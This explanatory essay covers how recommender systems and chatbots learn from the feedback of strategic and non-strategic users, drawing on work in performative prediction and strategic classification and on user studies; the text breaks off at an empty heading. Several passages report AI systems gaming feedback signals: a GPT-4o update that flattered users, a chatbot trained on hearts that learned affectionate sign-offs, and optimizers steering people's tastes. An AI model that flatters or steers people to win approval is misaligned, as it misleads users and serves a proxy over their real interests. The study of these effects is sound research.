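# Learning from feedback when some users respond strategically and others do not

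## Feedback, strategic users and systems that change their own data

Recommender systems and AI assistants learn what people want from feedback such as ratings, clicks, likes and choices between two answers, and they use what they learn to choose what to show next. A like therefore records a reaction to one song or answer and also affects which ones come later. Some people consider that later effect when they click, and others simply react. Two branches of machine learning theory, strategic classification and performative prediction, study systems that influence their own data in this way. They provide most of the tools for analyzing what happens when a system learns from both kinds of people at once.

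Two people can like a song equally and still give a streaming service different feedback. One presses "like", while the other doesn't because they expect the service to respond with a dozen more songs like it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes a Spotify user who ignores a "guilty pleasure" song for this reason, and reports an experiment with a custom music player which found that people do adapt their feedback in this way.

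A strategic user chooses feedback partly for its effect on what the system does later. A non-strategic user, whom many papers call "naive" or "sincere", gives feedback on the present output alone. Any large service has a mixed population of both, and its logs usually don't show which users are strategic. The optimizer is the system together with its operator, which chooses outputs to maximize the feedback or a score learned from it.

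### From a thumbs-up to a trained model

Reward learning means fitting a function that scores outputs from human feedback, so that an operator can train a system to score highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard recipe for language models. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of such choices, gives each answer $i$ a score $r_i$ and puts the probability that a person prefers $i$ to $j$ at

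$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z)=\frac{e^{z}}{1+e^{z}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 73 choose A. The scores that make this result most likely differ by $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1. In practice, a reward model (a language model altered to return a single number) learns to score any answer to any prompt by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over many thousands of comparisons.

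The operator then trains the language model itself, the policy $\pi$, to produce answers that earn a high reward $r$. A penalty holds it near its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' outputs differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 0.5, the best policy gives A about 88% of the time, so a 73–27 split among people becomes an 88–12 split in outputs. A smaller $\beta$ would make the outputs even more uneven.

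Now suppose 20 of those 73 people still prefer A but choose B, because they expect a vote for A to bring them too much of it. The count becomes 53 to 47, the gap in scores drops from 1 to 0.12, and the best policy gives A only 56% of the time, even though nobody's taste has changed. Nothing in the fit looks wrong, because a crowd of nearly indifferent people would produce the same split.

Many deployed products collect only thumbs or emoji, not comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot on the hearts that users can attach to messages. People leave one on roughly 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict the chance of a heart, then added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They used the combined rewards to train new versions of the chatbot and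 tested them with users. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts collected 28% more of them than the baseline. Training too hard on hearts also taught the model to end conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!".

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests, which is strong evidence that the score predicts hearts. The correlation doesn't show whether a heart means that the answer served the person, and Han and colleagues treat hearts as a proxy.

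After a model is retrained and redeployed, the next batch of feedback comes from people reacting to the new model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into reward signals and ships a new version as often as every five hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including the thumbs data.

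### Users who respond to the rule

Strategic classification began as a theory of people gaming a test. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school used the number of books to decide admissions, parents would soon buy books that nobody reads to raise their count.

Their model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a rule $f$ that maps each description $x$ of a person to $+1$ (accept) or $-1$ (reject). Contestant sees the rule and may change $x$ into some $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$. The best response, meaning the action with the highest payoff given the rule, is

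$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{y}\; f(y) - c(x,y).$$

Contestant gains 2 when the verdict changes from $-1$ to $+1$, so it changes the description only when a change that costs less than 2 turns a rejection into an acceptance. Jury wants the published rule $f$ to give the right verdict on the person's original description $x$, so it maximizes $\Pr[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))]$, where $h$ is the true classification and $\Delta(x)$ is the description Contestant submits.

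In an example with invented numbers, the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.03. If the school publishes a cutoff of 100, a family with 50 books pays 1.5 to get in, while a family with 20 would have to pay 2.4 and doesn't try. If the school anticipates this, it can publish a cutoff of 166 instead. A family with 100 books then buys 66 more for 1.98 and gets in, while a family with 99 would need 67, at 2.01, and doesn't buy them. The rule now admits exactly the children the school wanted, but some of their families have to buy many books they won't read.

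It does so only if everyone responds strategically. A family with 120 books that doesn't know about the cutoff, or chooses not to buy more books, fails a test it should pass. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that most of the literature assumes that all agents can respond strategically, which leaves out such families.

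Likes differ from admissions in two further ways that matter when applying the theory to them. Parents who buy books change a feature, a fact about themselves that the rule uses as input, whereas a like or a vote between two answers is closer to a label, the thing the system is trying to learn to predict. Podimata's survey leaves strategic changes to labels to a separate line of work. The users' aims also differ, since Contestant wants to be accepted once, while a listener wants good recommendations repeatedly and in that respect often has the same goal as the service.

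Cen and colleagues therefore model the listener as a player in a repeated game. At each step $t$ the system shows an item $Z_t$, the user responds with a behaviour $B_t$, and the user receives a payoff $U(Z_t,B_t)$. A non-strategic user picks the behaviour with the best immediate payoff:

$$B_t = \arg\max_{B} U(Z_t, B).$$

A strategic user chooses a policy for responding across all $T$ steps to maximize the expected total $\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t,B_t)$, knowing that later items depend on earlier behaviour. When there is only one step, $T=1$, strategic and non-strategic users behave the same way.

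Suppose that pressing "like" on the song is worth 0.5 to the listener now, because it saves the track, and that the listener enjoys the song equally either way. If the listener presses the button, the next ten songs will be similar to this one and worth 0.2 each. Otherwise they will be the usual mix, worth 0.6 each. The total is 2.5 with the like and 6 without it, so a strategic user doesn't press the button, while a non-strategic user presses it for the immediate 0.5.

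Strategic users base this calculation on their beliefs about how the system works. In Cen and colleagues' model those beliefs can be wrong, so a strategic user who misunderstands the algorithm will distort the data just as readily as one who understands it, and in a direction that is harder to guess.

### Models that change their own data

Performative prediction starts from the other end, with the model and the data it meets after deployment. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default more likely. Ordinary supervised learning has no place for this, since it assumes a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, replaced the fixed distribution with a distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the data that appear once someone deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. The natural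 measure of a model is then its average loss on the data it brings about, its performative risk:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model can be good in two different senses here. It is performatively stable if it is optimal for the very data its deployment produces, so that retraining on those data would return the same model:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

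It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss of all when each model faces the data it produces itself:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

The formulas for stability and optimality look nearly alike, but the definition of stability holds the data fixed while comparing models, whereas the definition of optimality lets the data change with each model.

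Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The coin flip can represent whether a listener in one group likes a recommended genre. The chance of liking it is $\tfrac12 + \mu + \varepsilon\theta$, where $\mu$ is the group's existing taste and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the system's influence, and the system forecasts $\tfrac12+\theta$. A second group has the mirror-image tastes. With squared error as the loss, the stable model is $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one is $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

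Put both $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ at 0.2:

| | Forecast | Actual share who like it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence ($\varepsilon=0$) | 70% | 70% | 0.2100 |
| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal model | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

The stable model's forecast of 75 percent is exactly right, though the forecast itself accounts for five of those percentage points. The optimal model overstates the share by almost seven points but has the lower loss, because overstating the share pushes listeners closer to unanimity, and a nearly unanimous group is easier to predict.

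Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the work that followed, split the performative risk to show where such gains come from. With $\phi$ for the model now in place and $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D})$ for the loss of $\theta$ on data $\mathcal{D}$,

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))\big].$$

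An operator can lower the first term by learning what people are like. Lowering the bracketed term is steering, meaning that the loss falls because people have changed. In the listener example, switching from the stable model to the optimal one adds 0.0069 to the loss through a worse fit to current data and removes 0.0111 through steering. An optimizer that maximizes reward can likewise find what people already like or make them easier to please.

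Retraining alone, if it settles, leads to a stable model. In the example, an operator who starts from $\theta=0.2$ and keeps refitting gets 0.24, then 0.248, and soon about 0.25. In some other settings, no stable model exists. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected there never contradict the model, even if a better one exists.

Strategic classification is a special case of this framework. Its distribution map takes each person $(x,y)$ in the original population, replaces $x$ with that person's best response to the published rule, and leaves the true label $y$ unchanged. The classifier Jury should publish is then the performatively optimal model. Perdomo and colleagues set out this construction, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also relies on strategic classification being a special case.

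A mixed population needs only one more step. If a share $p$ of users is strategic, the data are a blend,

$$\mathcal{D}(\theta) = p\,\mathcal{D}_S(\theta) + (1-p)\,\mathcal{D}_N(\theta),$$

and an operator without labels for the two groups sees only the total. It would be tempting to drop the $\theta$ from the non-strategic part and treat $\mathcal{D}_N$ as a fixed background of honest reactions. That would be a mistake.

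### Three ways feedback can depend on the system

Performative effects do not require anyone to scheme. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation app that names the fastest route. Drivers take it, the road fills up, and the forecast fails, although no driver was trying to fool the app. Feedback can depend on the system in the same innocent manner, and it helps to keep three routes apart:

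- Anticipation. The user's tastes stay fixed, but the user picks a response with later outputs in view. The listener who withholds a like belongs here.
- Change. The system's outputs alter what the user enjoys, believes or approves of, and the user then reports the altered reaction faithfully. In terms of the model above, the payoff $U$ itself shifts with what the user has seen.
- Neither. The user would respond to any given output in the same way under every system. The data still differ from one system to the next, because each system shows people different things.

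Calling users "non-strategic" means only that they don't anticipate how the algorithm will respond to their feedback. A listener might at first enjoy three in ten songs of some genre, hear the genre daily for months because the service promotes it, and end up enjoying six in ten. Each like would be an honest response to the song playing, given without any thought of the algorithm, but the likes would still depend on the algorithm throughout.

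A user who maximizes only the immediate payoff may still respond differently under different algorithms if their tastes can change, though the formal literature can obscure this. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) defines such a user as naive and adds that a naive user behaves the same whatever algorithm the platform runs. That second property follows only with a further assumption, stated openly in the paper's model, that payoffs are fixed in advance. The assumption is reasonable in a paper about anticipation, but it does not hold once tastes can change.

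*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops the assumption of fixed tastes and shows that alignment methods which treat preferences as static may implicitly reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. It compares eight definitions of what an aligned system should do when preferences can change, and finds that each either tolerates undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024), Dean, Dong and colleagues argue that designers should write explicit mathematical models of how AI systems and users affect each other. The basic form of performative prediction cannot represent all of these effects because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the environment in it reacts to each model as though it were the first one deployed. Modelling a taste that builds up over months requires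 an extended version that accounts for the past.

Even a user who neither looks ahead nor changes can mislead an optimizer if they are susceptible, meaning that their approval can be won by means that do not serve them. If someone always gives a thumbs-up to flattery, a system that searches for whatever earns a thumbs-up will find that flattery works. OpenAI noted after the GPT-4o episode that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Being susceptible is different from being non-strategic. Someone may ration likes carefully to protect a playlist and still approve of flattery, while another person who never thinks about algorithms may find a chatbot's compliments grating.

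### Two claims about mixed populations

Let an optimizer train on the pooled feedback of a mixed population. One claim about the result is that its influence falls hardest on non-strategic users. Influence can't mean just any change in what people click, or the claim would come close to being false by definition, as strategic users are the very people whose clicks respond to the rule. It has to mean a change in what a user wants, or a loss in how well the outputs serve that user, compared with a system whose operator did not train on the feedback. With $I(u)$ for the size of that effect on user $u$, the claim reads

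$$\mathbb{E}[\,I(u)\mid u \text{ non-strategic}\,] \;>\; \mathbb{E}[\,I(u)\mid u \text{ strategic}\,].$$

The two readings of influence need separate evidence, because a system can serve a user worse without changing them at all. The claim could be false under either reading. If susceptibility determines who is affected, and strategic users are as susceptible as everyone else, the averages for the two groups may be the same.

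The other claim is that feedback from non-strategic users is less trustworthy than it appears. It appears very trustworthy: Cen and colleagues observe that platforms typically assume users behave in the non-strategic way and call the result "ground truth". Let $v(Z)$ be the value of an output to the user on the user's own reflection, and $\hat r(Z)$ the reward fitted to non-strategic feedback alone, on the same scale. The claim is that optimization widens the gap between them:

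$$\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\pi}[\hat r(Z)-v(Z)] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r(Z)-v(Z)],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy trained on $\hat r$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from. An operator who checks the reward only against more feedback of the same kind would not notice, since the feedback would agree. The inequality makes no comparison with strategic users, whose feedback may well be worse.

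Direct evidence on either inequality is scarce. Most theorems about strategic users leave out non-strategic ones, and neither Meta's data on heart reactions nor OpenAI's data on thumbs ratings showed which users were acting strategically. Much of the case for or against each claim therefore relies on extrapolating from populations with only one kind of user to populations with both.

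## How strategic users change the feedback they give

A listener who withholds a like is guessing what the service would do with it. In a 2023 paper on user strategization, Cen and colleagues describe a platform that learns from each response, then work out what a user who understood the platform would do. They find that strategic users can help a platform that keeps its algorithm fixed, but the data these users produce can mislead the platform once it changes the algorithm.

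The platform in their model starts with a finite list of user models $\hat q_1, \hat q_2, \dots$, each of which gives the probability that a user responds with behaviour $B$ to an item $Z$. An algorithm $p$ turns the platform's current estimate of the user into recommendations. After each response the platform updates the probability $\mu_t(\hat q_i)$ of every user model by Bayes' rule:

$$\mu_{t+1}(\hat q_i) \;\propto\; \mu_t(\hat q_i)\;\hat q_i(B_t \mid Z_t).$$

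The user knows the list and the algorithm, and chooses a policy $q$ for responding. Call the non-strategic policy of always taking the best immediate payoff $q_N$. A strategic user works out where the platform's estimate would settle under each possible policy, and picks the one with the best long-run payoff:

$$q^* = \arg\max_{q}\;\min_{\mu \in M(q)}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(Z,B) - \lambda\, d(q, q_N)\,\big].$$

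Here $M(q)$ is the set of estimates the platform may settle on if the user follows $q$, $d$ measures how far $q$ departs from the non-strategic policy, and $\lambda$ is the effort of departing from it. The estimate may not settle on a single point, so the user plans for the worst case, which is why there is a minimum.

This version of the model includes only long-run payoffs, whereas the version behind the music-player experiment adds up payoffs over $T$ steps. The choice matters because, if users discounted the future, a platform could weaken their incentive to act strategically by waiting longer before it used their data. Cen and colleagues doubt this would work because they think people reason about how a platform uses their clicks without much regard for when.

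### The viewer who skips comedies

In one worked example, a platform offers horror films and comedies. There are three user models: a user who clicks only on horror films, one who clicks only on comedies, and one who clicks on both. The platform earns 1 for every click. The user gains 1 by clicking on a film they like, loses 1 by clicking on a film they dislike, and gets nothing by ignoring a film.

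Suppose a viewer likes a lot of horror and a few comedies. The horror-only model gives a click on a comedy zero probability, so a single such click permanently rules that model out. If the viewer clicks on everything they like, the platform settles on the model that predicts clicks on both genres and fills half the feed with comedies. If the viewer never clicks on a comedy, the platform settles on the horror-only model, and 99% of the feed is horror.

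Suppose there are 100 horror films and 100 comedies, and the viewer likes 60 of the horror films and 20 of the comedies. They click on 40% of recommendations in the mixed feed and about 59% in the horror feed, even though they now ignore the occasional comedy they would have enjoyed. Both the viewer and the platform are better off with the horror feed.

Cen and colleagues prove that this result holds beyond the example. If the algorithm stays fixed and the user and the platform have identical payoffs, a strategic user never leaves the platform worse off than a non-strategic one would. The same is true in cases like this one, where the platform wants clicks and the viewer wants to click only on films they like. The platform's list of user models is too crude to describe the viewer, so the viewer behaves like whichever model on the list gives them the best feed. The guarantee no longer applies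 when the interests of the user and the platform conflict more sharply.

Now suppose the operator decides to show less toxic content and cuts the weight of every toxic film by 90%. Say this affects 55 of the 60 horror films this viewer likes and all 80 of the comedies they dislike. The logs show a 60% click rate on horror and no clicks on comedies, so the operator expects the viewer to keep clicking on about 60% of recommendations. But the viewer would like only 21% of the new horror feed. They do better by clicking only on comedies from now on, and they then click on about 70% of the films in the resulting comedy feed. The operator could not have predicted this from the logs, because the viewer had been hiding an interest in comedies. Cen and colleagues also construct cases in which the platform predicts that a new algorithm will lower its payoff when the payoff would actually rise.

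Part of the error in my numbers would go away if the operator stopped treating all horror films alike.

The general theorem holds even when the platform's list of user models is fine enough to approximate any behaviour. For some new algorithm arbitrarily close to the old one, the prediction can still miss by nearly the largest possible margin, provided the platform's payoff is about equally variable under every estimate. This can happen because a small change to the algorithm can tip a strategic user from one plan to a completely different one. The result is a worst case, since the user's payoffs in the proof are chosen to make the prediction fail, and it doesn't show how many real users have payoffs like that.

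A longer list of user models can also hurt the platform. It couldn't if the user's clicks stayed the same, as the theorem assumes. But the viewer in the example gets a good feed only because the platform mistakes selective clicking for a pure taste for horror. Suppose the platform adds a model that matches the selective clicking more closely but leads to a feed the viewer doesn't want. The viewer then has to move even further from their honest reactions to get decent recommendations, and the platform can end up with a lower payoff than before.

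Neither problem arises in the model when users are non-strategic, again assuming that their tastes stay fixed. The platform can then predict its payoff under a new algorithm as precisely as it likes by making its user models finer, and adding models never lowers its payoff.

### The music-player experiment

Researchers can't tell from ordinary logs whether people behave like the viewer in the example, because platforms record clicks but not the tastes and beliefs behind them. In their music-player experiment, Cen and colleagues therefore changed what participants believed about the algorithm, while selecting songs independently of what participants did.

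The study recruited 750 people online and analysed 657 of them, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or produced extreme readings. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions on a player with buttons for liking, disliking, skipping and restarting songs. The player picked songs at random from a bank of 196, so participants' clicks did not affect which songs it picked.

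The researchers varied participants' incentives and the information they had about the algorithm. For the incentive condition, they told half the participants that they would receive personalized recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study's purpose was to learn what music the general population likes. For the information condition, they gave participants one of three messages after the first session. They told some that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. They told the rest only to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora.

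The messages had a large effect on how often participants rated songs. In the second session, those who were told that likes mattered rated an average of 11.7 songs with a like or dislike, against 6.4 for those who were told that listening time mattered. The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, but these averages give about 1.8. Compared with people who had no new information, the likes message increased the number of ratings by 2.9 and the listening-time message reduced it by 3.0. The messages had no clear effect on average listening time or on how often people skipped songs within the first five seconds.

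Participants who were promised recommendations also gave 3.6 more ratings, made more quick skips and clicked more on the player's other controls. They spent less time on each song, which fits sorting through music to train an algorithm better than listening for enjoyment. The table shows how many extra actions the promise produced in the second session, for all participants and for subgroups.

| | Likes and dislikes | Quick skips | Other clicks |
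|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 3.6 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| Over 35 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 12.6 |
| Under 35 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| Use music apps more than once a week | 4.7 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Use music apps less often | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The researchers expected younger people to be more strategic, but didn't find that they were. Younger participants responded to the promise with more quick skips than older participants, a statistically significant difference, but the age groups did not differ significantly in ratings or other clicks. Frequent users of music apps increased their ratings significantly more than infrequent users did, as one would expect if people plan ahead more when they have more to gain. These comparisons are rough. Only about 200 participants were infrequent users, and the researchers recruited too few people under 25 to study them as planned. They had also meant to study TikTok users,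 but left the TikTok question out of the survey by mistake.

Cen and colleagues argue that the results can't all be explained by participants doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Each participant saw only one version of the incentive, so it would have been hard to guess what the researchers were comparing. Participants also changed behaviours that nobody had mentioned to them. Those who heard about listening time gave fewer likes, and those who expected recommendations clicked more on the player's controls. The researchers add that a wish to please wouldn't lead older and younger people to respond differently. They also cite a change in how much listening times varied among people who got the likes message, but that result fell short of significance ($p = 0.06$).

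The argument is stronger for the incentive than for the messages. A person who expects nothing from the algorithm has no selfish reason to care how it works, so under the model, the messages should mainly affect people who expected recommendations. The researchers found no significant interaction of this kind. They suggest that people bring habits from real platforms into the laboratory, which would make even the comparison group somewhat strategic. Some participants may also have used whichever signal they had heard about just to be helpful.

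The incentive could have had its effect without anyone misreporting their tastes. Someone who wants better recommendations may press "like" on more of the songs they really do like. That would still skew the pooled data, because people trying to train the system would supply more of the ratings, but it is a different problem from people hiding or inventing preferences.

The survey that followed gives better evidence of misreporting. It asked whether people ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or hide things from it on the platforms they normally use. About 47% described doing so, 28% didn't, and 25% gave unclear answers. In their theoretical paper, Cen and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that "over half" of users consciously strategize, a little more than the survey's 47%. The survey figures are rough, since ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions and the shares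 have standard deviations of 16 to 21 percentage points.

The written answers show that people distort their feedback in opposite directions. One participant hated a song by the band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk music. Others held back likes from songs they enjoyed so that one artist wouldn't take over their feed. One YouTube user liked and disliked videos almost at random to stay unpredictable. An operator who knew that half of all users were strategic still wouldn't know whether to adjust a song's likes up or down.

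### Why minority users might avoid what they like

The example of the viewer who skips comedies involves only one user. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) studies a platform that learns from many users and sorts them by taste. It models viewing as a signalling game, in which someone with private information (here, a user who knows their own tastes) acts so that someone else can infer it.

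The platform first commits to a rule that turns a viewing history into a recommendation. A new user then goes through a "cold start", in which the platform shows a mix of content and records what the user watches. After that it serves the user one type of content. Let $\theta_j$ be the share of type-$j$ items the user likes and $a_j$ the share they watch. Watching a liked item is worth 1 and watching a disliked item costs 1, so for each item of type $j$ shown, the user's average payoff during the cold start is

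$$2\min\{\theta_j, a_j\} - a_j.$$

A user who likes half of the mainstream videos gets a payoff of 0.5 by watching exactly those, and 0 by watching all of them or none. A non-strategic user therefore watches just what they like, $a_j=\theta_j$, and a platform that assumes this infers their tastes correctly. A strategic user also counts the later payoff, $\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\theta_x$, where $x$ is the type of content the platform will serve and $\delta$ measures how much the user values future payoffs. Haupt and colleagues prove that if $\delta$ is high enough, it can't be an equilibrium for every user to watch just what they like and for the platform to assume that they do. The proof assumes that the platform serves at least two types of content, that no user is indifferent between them, and that every user likes some but not all items of each type.

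In the main example, a majority and a minority each have a favourite type of content, and both also like mainstream content. Majority users watch what they like. Minority users avoid all mainstream content, although they like it as often as their own group's content, because watching it could make them look like majority users. They also watch everything in their group's favourite category, including items they don't enjoy. As a result, their tastes look much narrower to the platform than they are.

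Exaggerating what they watch benefits each minority user individually but can hurt the minority as a whole. When there are two groups, Haupt and colleagues prove that a user would be at least as well off if the other members of their group watched honestly. The platform learns from the exaggerated viewing that minority users never watch mainstream content, so it is harder for a member to be recognized without exaggerating too.

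The result holds even though the platform in the model has the same payoffs as its users. This is consistent with the earlier theorem that a strategic user with identical payoffs never hurts the platform, because that theorem concerns one user and a fixed algorithm. Here the platform's rule depends on how the whole group behaves, so a plan that works for one user can make the rule worse once all similar users adopt it.

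Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 American TikTok users in December 2022 and January 2023, and nearly 60% reported doing something to curate their feed. One respondent watched videos from the "correct" category to the end, whether or not they were interesting, and skipped the "wrong" ones. The 60% figure probably overstates how much feedback is misleading, because the most common tactic, which 21% mentioned, was making sure to watch content they wanted more of, and people who never think about the algorithm also watch what they like.

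Nearly 30% of respondents said they would watch a wider range of content if TikTok had a private mode that didn't record viewing. Ten of them had in mind things they didn't want to be associated with, which is closer to embarrassment than to strategy. Another 18 wanted to watch things that would otherwise clog their feed, or to explore new kinds of content. The answers don't show whether members of minorities hold back more than others, so only the model supports that part of the argument.

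### Strategic people or strategic moments

In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, a position paper from Google Research, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) expect users to behave non-strategically for the most part. They think any strategic behaviour will be limited and often cooperative, such as boosting a favourite artist. They reason that people rarely think through how a whole recommendation system would respond to them. They expect creators and sellers to be much more strategic.

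Some of this disagreement is about what "strategic" means. Boutilier and colleagues describe a listener who picks a song they don't much like so that the service will suggest better ones by the same artist. If the listener believes that the service follows a fixed policy or acts in their interest, Boutilier and colleagues call this planning. They reserve "strategic" for cases where the user anticipates another party's reactions, such as trying to stop a service from pushing content against their interests. By that standard, the viewer who skips comedies isn't strategic either. The distinction matters little for a system that learns from feedback, because a misleading click distorts the data whether the user was cooperating with the service or resisting it.

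Researchers also disagree about how common such behaviour is. Boutilier and colleagues offer an expectation but no measurements, and the surveys count against them. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 American users of recommendation platforms in May 2025. Of these, 68 had deliberately interacted with something to change their own recommendations and 62 had deliberately avoided interacting for the same reason, so at least 30 had done both. Only 32 had tried to influence what other people see.

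But these questions asked whether people had *ever* done so. A person who once skipped a video to keep it out of their feed counts the same as one who plans every click. If two-thirds of users are strategic with one click in ten, and everyone clicks equally often, then strategic clicks make up less than 7% of the data. So Boutilier and his co-authors could be right that most feedback is non-strategic, even though most people have been strategic at some point.

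Cen and colleagues note that the design of their music-player experiment can't show how many people strategized. The average increase of 3.6 ratings could come from everyone rating a few more songs or from a quarter of participants rating 14 more. They did see effects across the range of participants, not only among the most active. The experiment also shows that a sentence or two about the algorithm is enough to change how people behave, which suggests that being strategic isn't purely a fixed trait.

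The theory also gives reasons to expect the same person to act differently in different situations. In the film example, a strategic viewer who likes only horror has nothing to hide, so they click exactly as a non-strategic viewer would. In the signalling model, the majority could act as strategically as the minority but gains nothing by doing so. A user who appears non-strategic may therefore be a strategic one whom the system already serves well. Some people in the surveys also vary their behaviour, curating their main account carefully and using a private window or a second account for everything else.

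All these studies concern recommendation feeds, and their evidence comes from lab experiments or self-reports. Chatbot users may have less to gain from shading their responses, because a heart or thumbs-up on an answer may help train a model that millions of people share, whereas a like on a music service changes the listener's own feed. Paid labelers have a different motive to misreport when they disagree about how a shared model should behave.

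For a mixed population, it makes more sense to count strategic acts of feedback than strategic people. The strategic share $p$ of the blended data also depends on the system in use, so it is a function $p(\theta)$. If an operator deploys a system that gives people less reason to strategize, as Cen and colleagues recommend, $p(\theta)$ should fall even though the users are the same. Treating the two groups as fixed is still a useful simplification when people's habits are stable, but a comparison between "strategic" and "non-strategic" users will often be between people who strategize frequently and people who do so rarely. The same person may also guard a music playlist closely but never think about what their reactions teach a chatbot.

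## What a mixed population does to repeated retraining

Operators usually deal with shifting feedback by retraining. They collect data under the current model, fit a new model to those data, deploy it and repeat. Whether this process settles depends largely on how abruptly people respond to a new model. Non-strategic users help it settle when responses change gradually, but even a few of them can keep it cycling when people aim for a sharp cutoff.

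### When retraining settles

With $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D})$ again standing for the average loss of model $\theta$ on data $\mathcal{D}$, one round of retraining is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathrm{Risk}\big(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)\big).$$

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated rounds converge under three conditions. The loss must be smooth, which means that its gradient changes at most $L$ times as fast as the model or the data do. It must also be strongly convex, with a curvature of at least $\gamma$ everywhere, so that each dataset has one clear best model. Finally, the distribution map must have low sensitivity, so that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data:

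$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert.$$

Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.

If two operators start from different models and each retrains once, the new distance between their models is at most $\rho = \varepsilon L/\gamma$ times the old one. When $\rho$ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. In the earlier example of listeners and a recommended genre, the factor is 0.2, so each round removes four-fifths of the remaining distance. If the loss also doesn't change too quickly with the data, the stable model is close to the optimal one.

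Retraining can fail if any of the three conditions is missing. If the loss is linear in $\theta$, the best model always lies at one end of the allowed range, and retraining can jump between the two ends forever, even when the model's influence is weak. Retraining can also cycle when the outcome responds abruptly to the forecast. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least ½, and 1 whenever it is lower. The retrained forecast then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists.

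Strategic users' behaviour can change gradually as a model changes. In a credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, applicants want the lowest possible predicted risk of default, but they face a penalty that grows with the square of each change they make. Their best response is to shift every feature they can control by $\varepsilon$ times its weight in the model. Even a small improvement in the score benefits them, so nobody aims for a particular cutoff, and a small change in the weights changes their behaviour only slightly.

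If a fixed share $p$ of the population is strategic and the other users' data never change, the sensitivity of the whole population falls to $p\varepsilon$. When $\rho = 1.5$ for an all-strategic population, the theorem does not guarantee convergence, but if half the users are non-strategic, $\rho$ falls to 0.75 and retraining converges. The benefit is smaller if the non-strategic users' tastes shift with what the system shows them. The total sensitivity can then be as high as $p\varepsilon_S + (1-p)\varepsilon_N$, where $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_N$ are the sensitivities of the strategic and non-strategic users.

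### A cutoff that never settles

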